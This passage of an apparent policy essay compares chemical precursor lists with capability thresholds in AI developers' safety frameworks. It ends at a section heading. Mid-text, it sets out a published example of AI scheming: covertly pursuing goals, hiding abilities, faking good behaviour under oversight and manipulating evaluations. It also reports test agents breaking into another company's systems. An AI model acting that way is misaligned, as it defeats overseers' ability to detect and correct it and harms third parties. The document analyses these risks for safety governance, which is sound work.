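# Choosing which upstream AI capabilities to restrict: lessons from chemical precursor controls

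## How chemical precursor lists and AI capability safeguards work

Precursor control is the regulation of chemicals, called precursors, that people can turn into chemical weapons or illegal drugs. Many precursors are also used to make medicines, plastics, dyes or detergents, so governments rarely ban them. Instead, they list selected precursors and set conditions for making and trading them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking set the international pattern.

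Several companies that build advanced AI have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, for instance when it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Some of the skills behind such an ability may appear in models well before the ability itself. Deciding whether to restrict those earlier skills, and which ones, resembles the problem that drafters of chemical precursor lists faced. They weighed how close an ingredient is to the harm, how much lawful use it has and how easily something else can replace it.

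### The chemical weapons schedules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member state runs a national authority that collects information from the country's companies and passes it to the OPCW. The treaty has three schedules, which list chemicals under different levels of control. Each schedule has one part for toxic chemicals and another for precursors, and an entry can cover a single chemical or a family of related ones.

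The guidelines in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* assign chemicals to schedules by weighing their danger and their nearness to a finished weapon against their peaceful uses. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a plain-language guide for diplomats, lists what industry makes from them. For the precursors on Schedule 1, the entry is "Nothing". Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is used in water-based inks, dyes and plastics. Triethanolamine, on Schedule 3, is used in personal care products and in home and car maintenance products.

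The controls are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3. The convention's verification rules nearly prohibit Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, may never have more than one tonne of them in total, and must open its main production facilities to regular inspection. A plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor in a year must declare this through its government, and above ten tonnes it can be inspected. For Schedule 3 chemicals, plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above 200 tonnes. The convention also limits trade with countries outside the treaty.

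According to the annex, the schedules are a tool for verification and do not define chemical weapons. Under a separate rule, the general purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended purpose, not on whether it appears on a schedule. A shampoo maker can therefore legally keep a tank of triethanolamine, even though it is a scheduled chemical, and a weapon built from an unlisted chemical is still illegal.

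### The drug convention's tables

The 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances lists precursors in two tables. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of experts in Vienna, assesses candidate substances, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, votes on them. INCB's *Red List* (2025), the official guide to the tables, has 43 entries in Table I and eight in Table II. Table I includes the medicines ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, acetic anhydride, and potassium permanganate. Table II consists largely of bulk solvents and acids, including acetone, toluene and sulphuric acid.

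Article 12 of the convention, reprinted in *International regulations* by Agencia Tributaria, the Spanish tax authority, sets out what governments must do and what they may do about substances on either table. They must monitor international trade in these substances in cooperation with manufacturers and traders, who must report suspicious orders. Shipments must carry papers that name the substance, quantity, exporter and importer, and those papers must remain available to inspectors for at least two years. Governments must also provide for the seizure of a substance if there is sufficient evidence that it is on its way to illicit manufacture. For Table I substances only, the exporting country must also send the importing country details of each shipment before it leaves, if the importing country has asked for this.

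Governments may, but need not, license manufacturers, distributors and their premises, require permits for particular operations, and prevent firms from stockpiling more than they need for normal business. The article also exempts pharmaceutical preparations whose listed ingredient would be hard to recover.

Article 12 does not stop a hardware shop from selling acetone. For most of these substances, listing works by producing information. Once traders know what normal orders look like and must report odd ones, diversions are easier to notice and seizures are easier to justify. Across the two treaties, the measures range from record-keeping, through reporting, declaration, inspection and licensing, to the near-ban of Schedule 1. Outright permission or prohibition is the exception. Applying this model to AI would mean adopting the whole range of measures.

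### Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. Its main part is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards must be in place.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decides when a model needs safeguards. Analysts first work out realistic ways in which someone could cause severe harm with a model. They then choose tasks that test for the abilities involved and set a threshold score. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause the harm. If it scores above, the developer adds safeguards and has a "red team" of testers try to get past them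 as an attacker would. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users do with it, limiting access to vetted people, and securing the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without any restrictions. The developer can use forecasts to prepare some of this in advance, but it puts the safeguards in place only when it has identified a capability to cause severe harm.

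OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three tracked areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. A capability must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The 2021 test resembles the consideration of substitutes under the drug convention, but none of the five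 criteria concerns the amount of lawful use.

This version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began to rewrite it in August. In the breach, AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI still used the old thresholds for its most important decision under the framework so far.

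That decision concerned GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model. The company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, planned to give defenders wider access later, and warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Two days after publishing that account, OpenAI announced a broad release in its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing even the highest threshold led to delay, conditions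 and tiered access, so the threshold is closer to Schedule 2 than to Schedule 1.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has organised its rules differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on December 2. It names four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making and deploying chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage;
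- the ability to stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind;
- AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely;
- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in sensitive fields, with AI research itself as the one that Anthropic tests for now.

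Anthropic sets out its own plans for each threshold and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry. For the first kind of weapons help, it plans to keep the protections it already uses: automatic filters that are hard to trick, access controls that exempt trusted users from the filters, payments to outsiders who find a way around the filters, and security for the model weights. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them while its competitors do not.

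The chemical treaties bind states, and states bind companies through national law. By contrast, Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their thresholds at any time. However, California and the European Union have begun to impose legal requirements in this field, and OpenAI addresses these requirements in a separate document.

### Where the thresholds sit

Most of these thresholds describe an ability close to the finished harm. Anthropic's wording for novel weapons is "end-to-end agent design and deployment", where "agent" means the toxic or infectious substance. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes a model that, once connected to equipment, can complete the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention. Its Critical level in cybersecurity includes devising and executing a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal.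 The less extreme weapons thresholds are about helping a novice rather than full automation, but the help must still be towards a usable weapon. On a plain reading, a model could be outstanding at one contributing task and stay below all the weapons thresholds if its users would still fail at the other tasks.

One exception is OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, which covers the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. This is a large part of many attacks but not a whole attack. Another is the company's list of "Research Categories", which works much like a watch list of items to monitor that are not under binding control. One item on it is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. This ability triggers no restriction by itself, but if a model with it has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI staff must write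 a report on the safeguards against the model acting on its own initiative.

The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case of one deliberately set early. Anthropic worries less about automated research itself than that it could make other threats "develop very quickly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this an early warning threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed it. In November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though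 this assessment is uncertain". The threshold still serves as a warning, but an imprecise one, because informed people date its crossing several months apart.

Anthropic's record offers reasons both for and against acting even earlier. The company writes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with milder safeguards attached. But its first policy, in 2023, had an early trigger, which required stricter safeguards if a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not warrant the stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically tighten safeguards.

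OpenAI has meanwhile moved controls earlier in a model's life by another route. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through staff use to public release. Unlike a precursor list, these controls do not single out particular skills.

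### The argument for restricting capabilities earlier

Call an AI skill that contributes to a harmful project without completing it an upstream capability. An end-to-end harmful capability is the ability to carry out every step of such a project, or to guide a person through every step. To gate a capability is to make training, release or access conditional on stated safeguards. The case for gating some upstream capabilities, before any model has the end-to-end kind, then rests on six premises:

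1. The harm depends on steps that analysts can identify.
2. Developers or governments can restrict at least one of those steps at acceptable cost to legitimate users.
3. People who lose access to that step cannot easily replace it with something else.
4. Whoever keeps the list can update it in time.
5. The upstream capability appears, and testers can measure it, before the end-to-end harmful capability arrives.
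6. Developers can restrict the upstream capability separately from the rest of the model.

Gating a capability is justified if all six conditions hold for that same capability, which is harder to satisfy than it looks. The conditions aren't met if restricting one skill imposes little burden but a different skill is the one that is hard to replace.

The first four premises carry over from chemical control, where governments have tested them for decades. The remaining two have no real counterpart there, because they hold automatically for physical chemicals. A drum of acetic anhydride exists before the drug is made, a laboratory can identify its contents, and a customs officer can hold it back without touching the rest of the cargo. Whether an AI skill can be detected and held back in the same way is an empirical question about how models learn.

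If a premise for restricting access to a capability fails, milder measures from the treaties may still apply. When a capability is too useful to restrict, developers might still record who uses it and report unusual patterns, as chemical traders do. When testers cannot yet measure a capability reliably, developers might put it on a watch list. Other failures are harder to address. If attackers have an equally good substitute, restricting access burdens lawful users and stops almost no attackers.

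## How close a step must be to the harm

A list of ingredients is useful only if its drafters know which steps lead to the harm and where each ingredient enters. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew which finished agents they wanted to prevent, and chemists could work backwards from each one through the reactions that produce it. The first premise of the case for restricting upstream AI capabilities is that analysts can do something similar by dividing a harmful project into steps and naming the skills each step requires.

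Anyone who works backwards from a harm has to decide where to stop. Every precursor has precursors of its own, and the chain eventually reaches salt, water and crude oil, which no treaty could control. The drafters of both chemical treaties needed a way to separate ingredients close enough to the harm from those too remote to list. AI researchers who want to act before a model is fully dangerous need to make the same distinction among capabilities.

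### Position and importance in the chemical treaties

The guidelines in OPCW's annex contain three grades of proximity. The closest, for Schedule 1, covers precursors that can be used in the "final single technological stage" of producing a Schedule 1 chemical, whether that stage takes place in a factory, inside a munition or anywhere else. The second, for Schedule 2, covers precursors that can take part in "one of the chemical reactions at the final stage of formation" of a Schedule 1 chemical or of a toxic chemical on Schedule 2. The third doesn't mention a final stage and allows a precursor to be placed on Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 because of "its importance in the production" of a listed chemical. For Schedule 3, that listed chemical can itself be a Schedule 2 precursor, so the treaty can cover precursors of precursors.

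These grades mix position, the number of stages between the ingredient and the weapon, with importance, how much the production depends on the ingredient. An ingredient used near the start may be harder to do without than one used at the very end. The guidelines neither define importance nor explain how to weigh it against position. They are just as imprecise about the danger of finished chemicals. A toxic chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if its properties "would" enable its use as a weapon, for Schedule 2 if they "could", and for Schedule 3 if they "might".

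Even counting the stages takes judgement. One technological stage can contain several chemical reactions. The glossary in INCB's *Precursors* (2025), the drug control board's annual report on the subject, calls a substance that forms between those reactions a chemical intermediate and notes that the next step normally consumes it at once. A chemist might therefore count three steps where an inspector, who can only look for things that someone could store or ship, might count one.

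The governments that negotiated the 1988 drug convention first tried to write proximity into the law. An early draft had one list for "immediate precursors" and another for "essential chemicals". Several delegations objected that neither term had an acceptable scientific definition, so countries might interpret them differently. The drafting group deleted both definitions, referred instead to substances on one list or the other, and added criteria and a procedure for placing substances on the lists. The list a substance was on would then determine whether it counted as an immediate precursor.

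INCB still uses these terms. An immediate precursor is "generally only one reaction step away from the end product", and a pre-precursor is a precursor of a precursor. The board also considers how easy a conversion is. Its surveillance list of unscheduled chemicals includes substances that people can convert into a scheduled precursor "by readily applicable means". By that test, a chemical two simple steps away can be closer to the harm than one a single difficult step away.

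The negotiators' solution would work for AI too. People could list upstream capabilities without first agreeing on a general definition of "upstream". They would still need criteria for choosing entries, and the treaties offer two candidates, position and importance.

### Precursory capabilities

The closest equivalent to a precursor list for AI comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether advanced models deceive people and evade safety tests. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose breaking each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. They call these "but for" skills, the same phrase lawyers use when they ask whether an accident would have happened but for the driver's speeding.

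Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be a locksmith, which requires handling tools, working precisely, coordinating hand and eye, and knowing how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. The burglary fails if the thief lacks any of these.

Pistillo and Stix also put the skills in causal order, with each one making later ones possible. This gradient runs from harmless basics to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They divide it into zones, so that a developer who finds a certain skill in a model can see roughly how far the model is from the red line. They contrast this with the thresholds in company safety frameworks, which need not be causally connected to one another.

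The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The palest zones contain the abilities to achieve goals and to reason about itself. Next come the abilities to reason that other agents can affect it, that they may oversee it, and that its goals differ from theirs. Further along, the system can work out that it is less likely to succeed if others discover its goals, so it would need to undermine their oversight. It can then act on this reasoning by pursuing goals covertly, hiding its abilities and faking good behaviour in tests, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red end, it can manipulate its evaluations without anyone noticing. The steps come in this order because a system can't see a need to undermine oversight until it grasps that others can affect it.

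Pistillo and Stix present the example only as an illustration. They recommend that a fuller version link the skills in a network, for instance with an arrow from achieving goals to achieving them covertly. Whether models acquire the skills in this order has to be tested empirically.

The idea comes from the event trees that engineers use to analyse nuclear accidents. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Engineers estimate a probability for each branch and multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that outcome. The scheming example keeps the sequence but leaves out the probabilities, so it shows which skills depend on which, not how much any of them adds to the danger.

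That omission matters less for sharing information, which is the use Pistillo and Stix had in mind. They want developers to tell a government AI safety institute about a precursory capability as soon as internal tests reveal it, before the model's release. The institutes would protect this information more strictly as the capabilities approached the red line. This is closer to the reporting duties of chemical traders than to a licence or a ban, and reporting a capability that turns out not to matter does little harm.

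### The proposal for a standard list

Pistillo (2025) goes further in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposing that precursory capabilities replace the capability thresholds in company frameworks, so that finding one could trigger safeguards. He also wants every company to use the same list of these capabilities. He notes that readers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in its first framework. Narrower skills would be easier to test for, and outsiders could more easily check whether a company had kept its commitments.

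Companies would first seek to agree on the list through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. National or, preferably, international standards organisations would then refine it with experts from universities and governments. Companies could adopt the finished standard by referring to it in their own policies, decide which listed skills would pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards, and commit in advance to safeguards for those skills.

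Pistillo also sets out the main objection, that such a list is not feasible. Researchers understand AI capabilities poorly, and new ones emerge quickly. Experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, or may agree too late. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, usually takes about three years to develop a standard. It might be easier to define the existing thresholds more precisely.

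He replies that experts can begin with the parts they agree on and build on a partial list. The industry forum could move faster than a standards body, and he cites a precedent from computing, where a small consortium developed a standard called SERT that later became part of an international one. He adds that the exercise would help researchers understand how harm could come about, even if the list stayed incomplete.

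The reply partly answers the objection about speed, though the pace of AI development is daunting. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An international standard begun when that framework came out would be due about now. An industry list could have been ready sooner, but only if rival companies had agreed on it.

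Starting with the skills experts agree on has another drawback, which Pistillo doesn't discuss. Experts will agree most readily on skills that are obviously necessary, such as following a long set of instructions. They are more likely to disagree about which difficult skill is holding attackers back, which is the information needed to choose what to restrict. A partial list could therefore be accurate but leave out the most useful skills.

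### How other early thresholds differ

Several other proposals also try to prepare for dangerous capabilities in advance, and it is easy to mistake them for precursor lists. Holden Karnofsky's "tripwires" are capabilities that would trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for choosing them:

- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces.
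- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If a quick, cheap fix would do, developers can apply it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible.
- Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. He looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
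- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

None of these concerns a capability's place in a chain, but the damage criterion favors capabilities near the end, because a skill that contributes to a catastrophe without completing it rarely does $10 billion of harm by itself. Karnofsky deliberately sets a high threshold. In principle, he wants the expected damage that safeguards prevent to outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses, and he gives less weight to harms that society could contain once it saw them coming. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks could respond to the early cases with better detection. Most of his six tripwires describe help with a whole operation, such as advising a nonexpert on both producing and releasing a weapon. The main exceptions are faster discovery of software vulnerabilities and the automation of AI research, which he chose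 partly because it could stand in for research abilities in many other fields.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, includes "pre-hazard thresholds", which are scores on cheap, existing tests. For weapons, one suggested test is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79%. A model that reaches the threshold must go through fuller and more expensive testing, and the developer's safeguards then depend on the results. METR describes the simple tests as only an approximate proxy for dangerous abilities. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, whether or not answering protocol questions is itself a step towards a weapon.

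OpenAI uses its five criteria for tracked categories to choose areas of harm, such as cybersecurity, and leaves the skills within each area to a later analysis. One criterion, a comparison with the tools of 2021, is also a "but for" test. OpenAI uses it to check whether the harm depends on AI, while Pistillo and Stix check whether the dangerous capability depends on a certain simpler skill. A skill can pass their test in an area that fails OpenAI's, for instance when criminals can already do the same damage with ordinary software.

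### Why necessity selects too much

Of these schemes, only precursory capabilities offer a rule for finding the steps before the harm. Under this "but for" test, a capability counts if the harm couldn't happen without it. Basic literacy passes, because a model that can't read can't guide anyone through a weapons project, plan a cyberattack or deceive its developers in writing. The test therefore treats reading the same as a rare laboratory skill, even though nobody proposes to restrict reading.

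Pistillo and Stix recognize part of this difficulty. They observe that a thief's hand-eye coordination is a basic skill required for many actions, whereas locksmithing enables more specific ones. But the components of autonomy they collect from OpenAI's early documents include "problem solving" and "understanding of programming", which are almost as broad as literacy. The gradient helps by placing such skills far from the red line, but it doesn't show where on the gradient restrictions should begin. When Pistillo turns the list into a trigger for safeguards, he leaves that choice to the companies.

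Knowing that a skill is necessary for harm is more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it. If a harmful capability requires a skill that a model lacks, the model lacks the capability too. Karnofsky proposes using easy-to-run tests of prerequisites in this way, because a model that fails them would presumably also fail the far harder limit evals. METR has developers look for tasks that seem prerequisite to a dangerous ability and that the model can't do even after a serious effort to make it succeed. A model that has the prerequisite may or may not be close to the dangerous ability, and the more general the prerequisite, the less we learn from finding it.

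The "but for" test can also select too few capabilities. Skilled people can find software flaws by hand, so automated flaw-finding is not strictly necessary for a cyberattack. An AI skill that made attacks a hundred times cheaper would still fail a literal version of the test, because attackers could still find flaws by hand. Most of the AI capabilities that worry governments are similar, in that they let many people do what a few could already do.

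### The binding step

A better measure is how much a skill changes the chance that the whole project succeeds. Suppose a project has three required steps, and a person working without AI has a 0.5 chance of completing each of the first two and a 0.1 chance of completing the third. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or one in forty. The table shows how different kinds of AI help would change that chance.

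| Help from AI | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | – |
| Much help with step 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | × 5 |
| Much help with step 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.045 | × 1.8 |
| Steps 1 and 2 made certain | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | × 4 |
| A little help with every step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.072 | × 2.9 |

The second and third rows involve the same amount of help, a gain of 0.4 at one step. That gain multiplies the chance of success by five at the hard step and by 1.8 at an easy one. Even perfect help with both easy steps achieves less than good help with the hard one. The hard step, which is the third, is therefore the binding step, meaning the one that most limits the success of the whole project. All three steps pass the "but for" test, because a zero at any step makes the product zero, so the test doesn't identify the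 binding step.

Raising a step's chance of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the project's chance of success by *q*/*p*. Since no chance can exceed 1, help with that step can multiply the project's chance by at most 1/*p*, which is two for each of the easy steps and ten for the hard one. Withholding the help divides the project's chance by the same *q*/*p*. If AI gave much help with both the first and third steps, the project's chance of success would be 0.225. Withholding help with the third step would cut this to 0.045, a fall of 80%, while withholding help with the first would cut it to 0.125, a fall of 44%.

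A step can be hard for reasons that AI doesn't change. If the third step requires practised manual skill or rare equipment, a model that only gives advice might raise the chance of completing it from 0.1 to 0.12, a factor of 1.2. Help with the first step would then matter more, even though the third would still be the main obstacle. A capability is worth restricting for its effect on success only if the step it helps with is hard *and* the AI makes that step much easier.

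The order of the steps does not affect this calculation. If the hard step came first, every figure for the whole project would be the same. This is a reason to be cautious about copying the convention's emphasis on the final stage, which makes more sense for chemicals than for skills. A late-stage precursor embodies the work that went before it, so someone who buys the output of the first two steps has only the third left to complete and succeeds with a chance of 0.1, four times the original figure. A model that is excellent at the last step does not supply that earlier work, so it is of no use to a person who never gets past the first step unless it can help there as well. Late steps may still be better targets because the skills they require have fewer lawful uses, but that argument does not depend on how close they are to the harm.

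The last row of the table shows a limit of any list of specific skills. A general improvement in a model that adds only 0.1 at each step nearly triples the chance of success, raising it more than a large improvement at step 1 does. Developers who watch for large jumps in single skills could overlook such an improvement.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the steps are independent, that there is only one route to the harm, and that the person makes one attempt, but any of these assumptions can be false. People who are good at hard steps tend to be good at easy ones, and if everyone who can do the third step can also do the first two, help with the first step adds nothing. Dependence can also make early help matter more. If careful work at the start makes the last step easier, so that help with step 1 also raises step 3 from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of success rises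 3.6-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Repeated attempts help most with steps that are easy to retry, since three tries at a 0.5 step give a 0.875 chance of at least one success. If a second route avoids the binding step, restricting help with that step may accomplish little.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the project. If the third step is split into three smaller tasks, each with a chance of success of about 0.46, their combined chance is still about 0.1, but no single task stands out from the steps at 0.5. The binding step seems to have disappeared, although the project is just as hard. This is the AI version of the disagreement between the chemist and the inspector. It makes sense to divide the project into units that a safeguard can act on, so if one filter or access rule would cover all three tasks, they should count as one step.

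Nuclear engineers can estimate the probabilities in their event trees from long records of failed pumps and valves, but catastrophic weapons attacks are fortunately too rare to provide such records. Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. METR suggests giving technically trained non-experts safe tasks that represent the skills needed for a weapon, and comparing those who have a model's help with those who don't. Running a separate experiment for each step would give estimates of the ratio *q*/*p*. To test the whole chain, a model could guide an amateur through an entire safe project of similar difficulty, in a limit eval of the sort Karnofsky describes. If the result differed greatly from the product of the results for the separate steps, the steps would not be independent.

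The first premise therefore holds better for some harms than for others. Specialists can name the steps to a known chemical weapon, but they are much less certain how likely each step is to succeed and how much AI changes that likelihood. For scheming, the steps are still conjecture. The premise holds better for cyberattacks, because they are common and defenders can study how they unfold.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is the closest a developer has come to writing the binding step into its rules. OpenAI places a model at the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The word "existing" ties the threshold to the bottlenecks at a particular time, and these can change. In the three-step example, once AI has raised the third step to 0.5, all three steps are equally hard, and further help with the first is as useful as further help with the third. So a capability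 that was not worth restricting can become worth restricting because models improved at something else.

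## How legitimate use affects the choice of control

A step that limits attackers can also be part of many people's ordinary work. For example, finding software flaws is a bottleneck for attackers, but engineers do it routinely to fix those flaws. The second premise of the case for restricting upstream capabilities is that developers or governments can restrict at least one such bottleneck without placing an unacceptable burden on legitimate users.

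Most of the ingredients that drafters of the chemical treaties considered had lawful uses, as upstream AI capabilities do. The drafters mostly used this to decide how strict a control should be, and seldom treated it as a reason to leave a dangerous chemical uncontrolled.

### Commercial quantities in the weapons schedules

The guidelines for each schedule in OPCW's annex end with a clause about lawful use. A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. It is a candidate for Schedule 2 if industry does not make it "in large commercial quantities", and for Schedule 3 if industry may make it in such quantities.

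A chemical's lawful uses can matter more than its history as a weapon. Past use as a weapon is a criterion for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have both been used as weapons, yet they are on Schedule 3, which has milder controls. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, manufacturers use them to make resins, polyurethane plastics and some agricultural chemicals. These uses are the most likely reason they are not on Schedule 1.

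The guidelines require drafters to consider all the criteria but do not assign them weights or define a large commercial quantity. *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), written for British companies, describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare". The word "roughly" is accurate because two careful drafters could use these criteria and place the same chemical in different schedules.

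The convention is more exact about what follows from a listing. Its Verification Annex, published by OPCW, sets these annual thresholds for each plant or facility:

| Chemicals | Must declare | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
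| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

The duties are also lighter for Schedule 3 than for Schedule 2. Plants that produce, process or consume a Schedule 2 chemical must declare it, but for Schedule 3 only producers must. A dye maker that consumes two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it, while a shampoo maker can consume any amount of triethanolamine without doing so. Schedule 2 declarations give exact quantities, whereas Schedule 3 producers choose from set ranges, the highest of which is "above 100,000 tonnes".

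Inspectors must give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant, they must give 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24 hours. The annex also limits the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year under the rules for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. The limit is three plus 5% of the plants the country has declared under those rules, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 1,000 such plants can receive only 20 of these inspections a year, so a typical plant gets none in most years.

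Even for Schedule 1 chemicals, the rules are somewhat looser for small lawful uses. Laboratories use saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, to calibrate tests for shellfish poisoning. A country must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but it can give notice on the day of the transfer if it is sending up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes.

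At the other extreme, even chemicals with huge lawful markets are subject to some monitoring. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because they could switch to making something more dangerous. High volume also makes diversion easier to hide. If a plant makes 100,000 tonnes a year, ten missing tonnes are only 0.01% of its output. But high volume makes strict control more expensive too, so light monitoring is a compromise.

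### Licit use in drug control

Article 12 of the 1988 drug convention, as reprinted by Agencia Tributaria, describes lawful use more fully. It requires INCB to take into account "the extent, importance and diversity of the licit use of the substance", along with how easily people could use alternatives. The convention does not define these words. On a natural reading, extent is the amount people use, importance is how much they would lose without it, and diversity is the number of different purposes it serves. A heart medicine made in small batches would score low on extent but high on importance, so tonnage alone would not show how much it matters.

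A substance can be added to the tables despite heavy lawful use. INCB has to find that traffickers frequently use it and that the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough to justify international action. INCB then sends the Commission on Narcotic Drugs an assessment, which must cover the likely effect of a listing on both lawful use and illicit manufacture. INCB's *Precursors 2021* (2021) describes the balance between free trade and preventing diversion as the core of the system.

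The European Union sorts the substances in the two tables into categories. Category 1 contains substances that supply the core molecule of a drug, including some with no known lawful use outside research. Category 2 contains less sensitive substances. Category 3 contains bulk chemicals that are important for making drugs but also have widespread lawful uses, and firms that trade them only within the EU need not register. A fourth category, for trade with countries outside the EU, covers medicines that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine.

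The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) estimates what this system costs. Lawful users in the EU consume 10.6 million tonnes of listed substances a year, and about 4,000 firms hold a licence or registration. Complying with the main duties costs these firms roughly €32 million a year, or about €3 a tonne. Of this, €22.5 million pays for collecting and checking customers' declarations of what they will use a substance for, and only €0.2 million pays for renewing licences and registrations. The Commission notes that there are no adequate safeguards to ensure these paper declarations are correct.

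Checking a firm once takes far less work than checking its customers' reasons for buying, which are also hard to verify. Similarly, an AI developer would likely find it easier to vet a laboratory once than to question its staff about every sensitive request.

In one survey, 29 of 81 firms said the rules imposed unnecessary burdens, while another 29 found the burdens acceptable.

### Ranking chemicals first and choosing controls second

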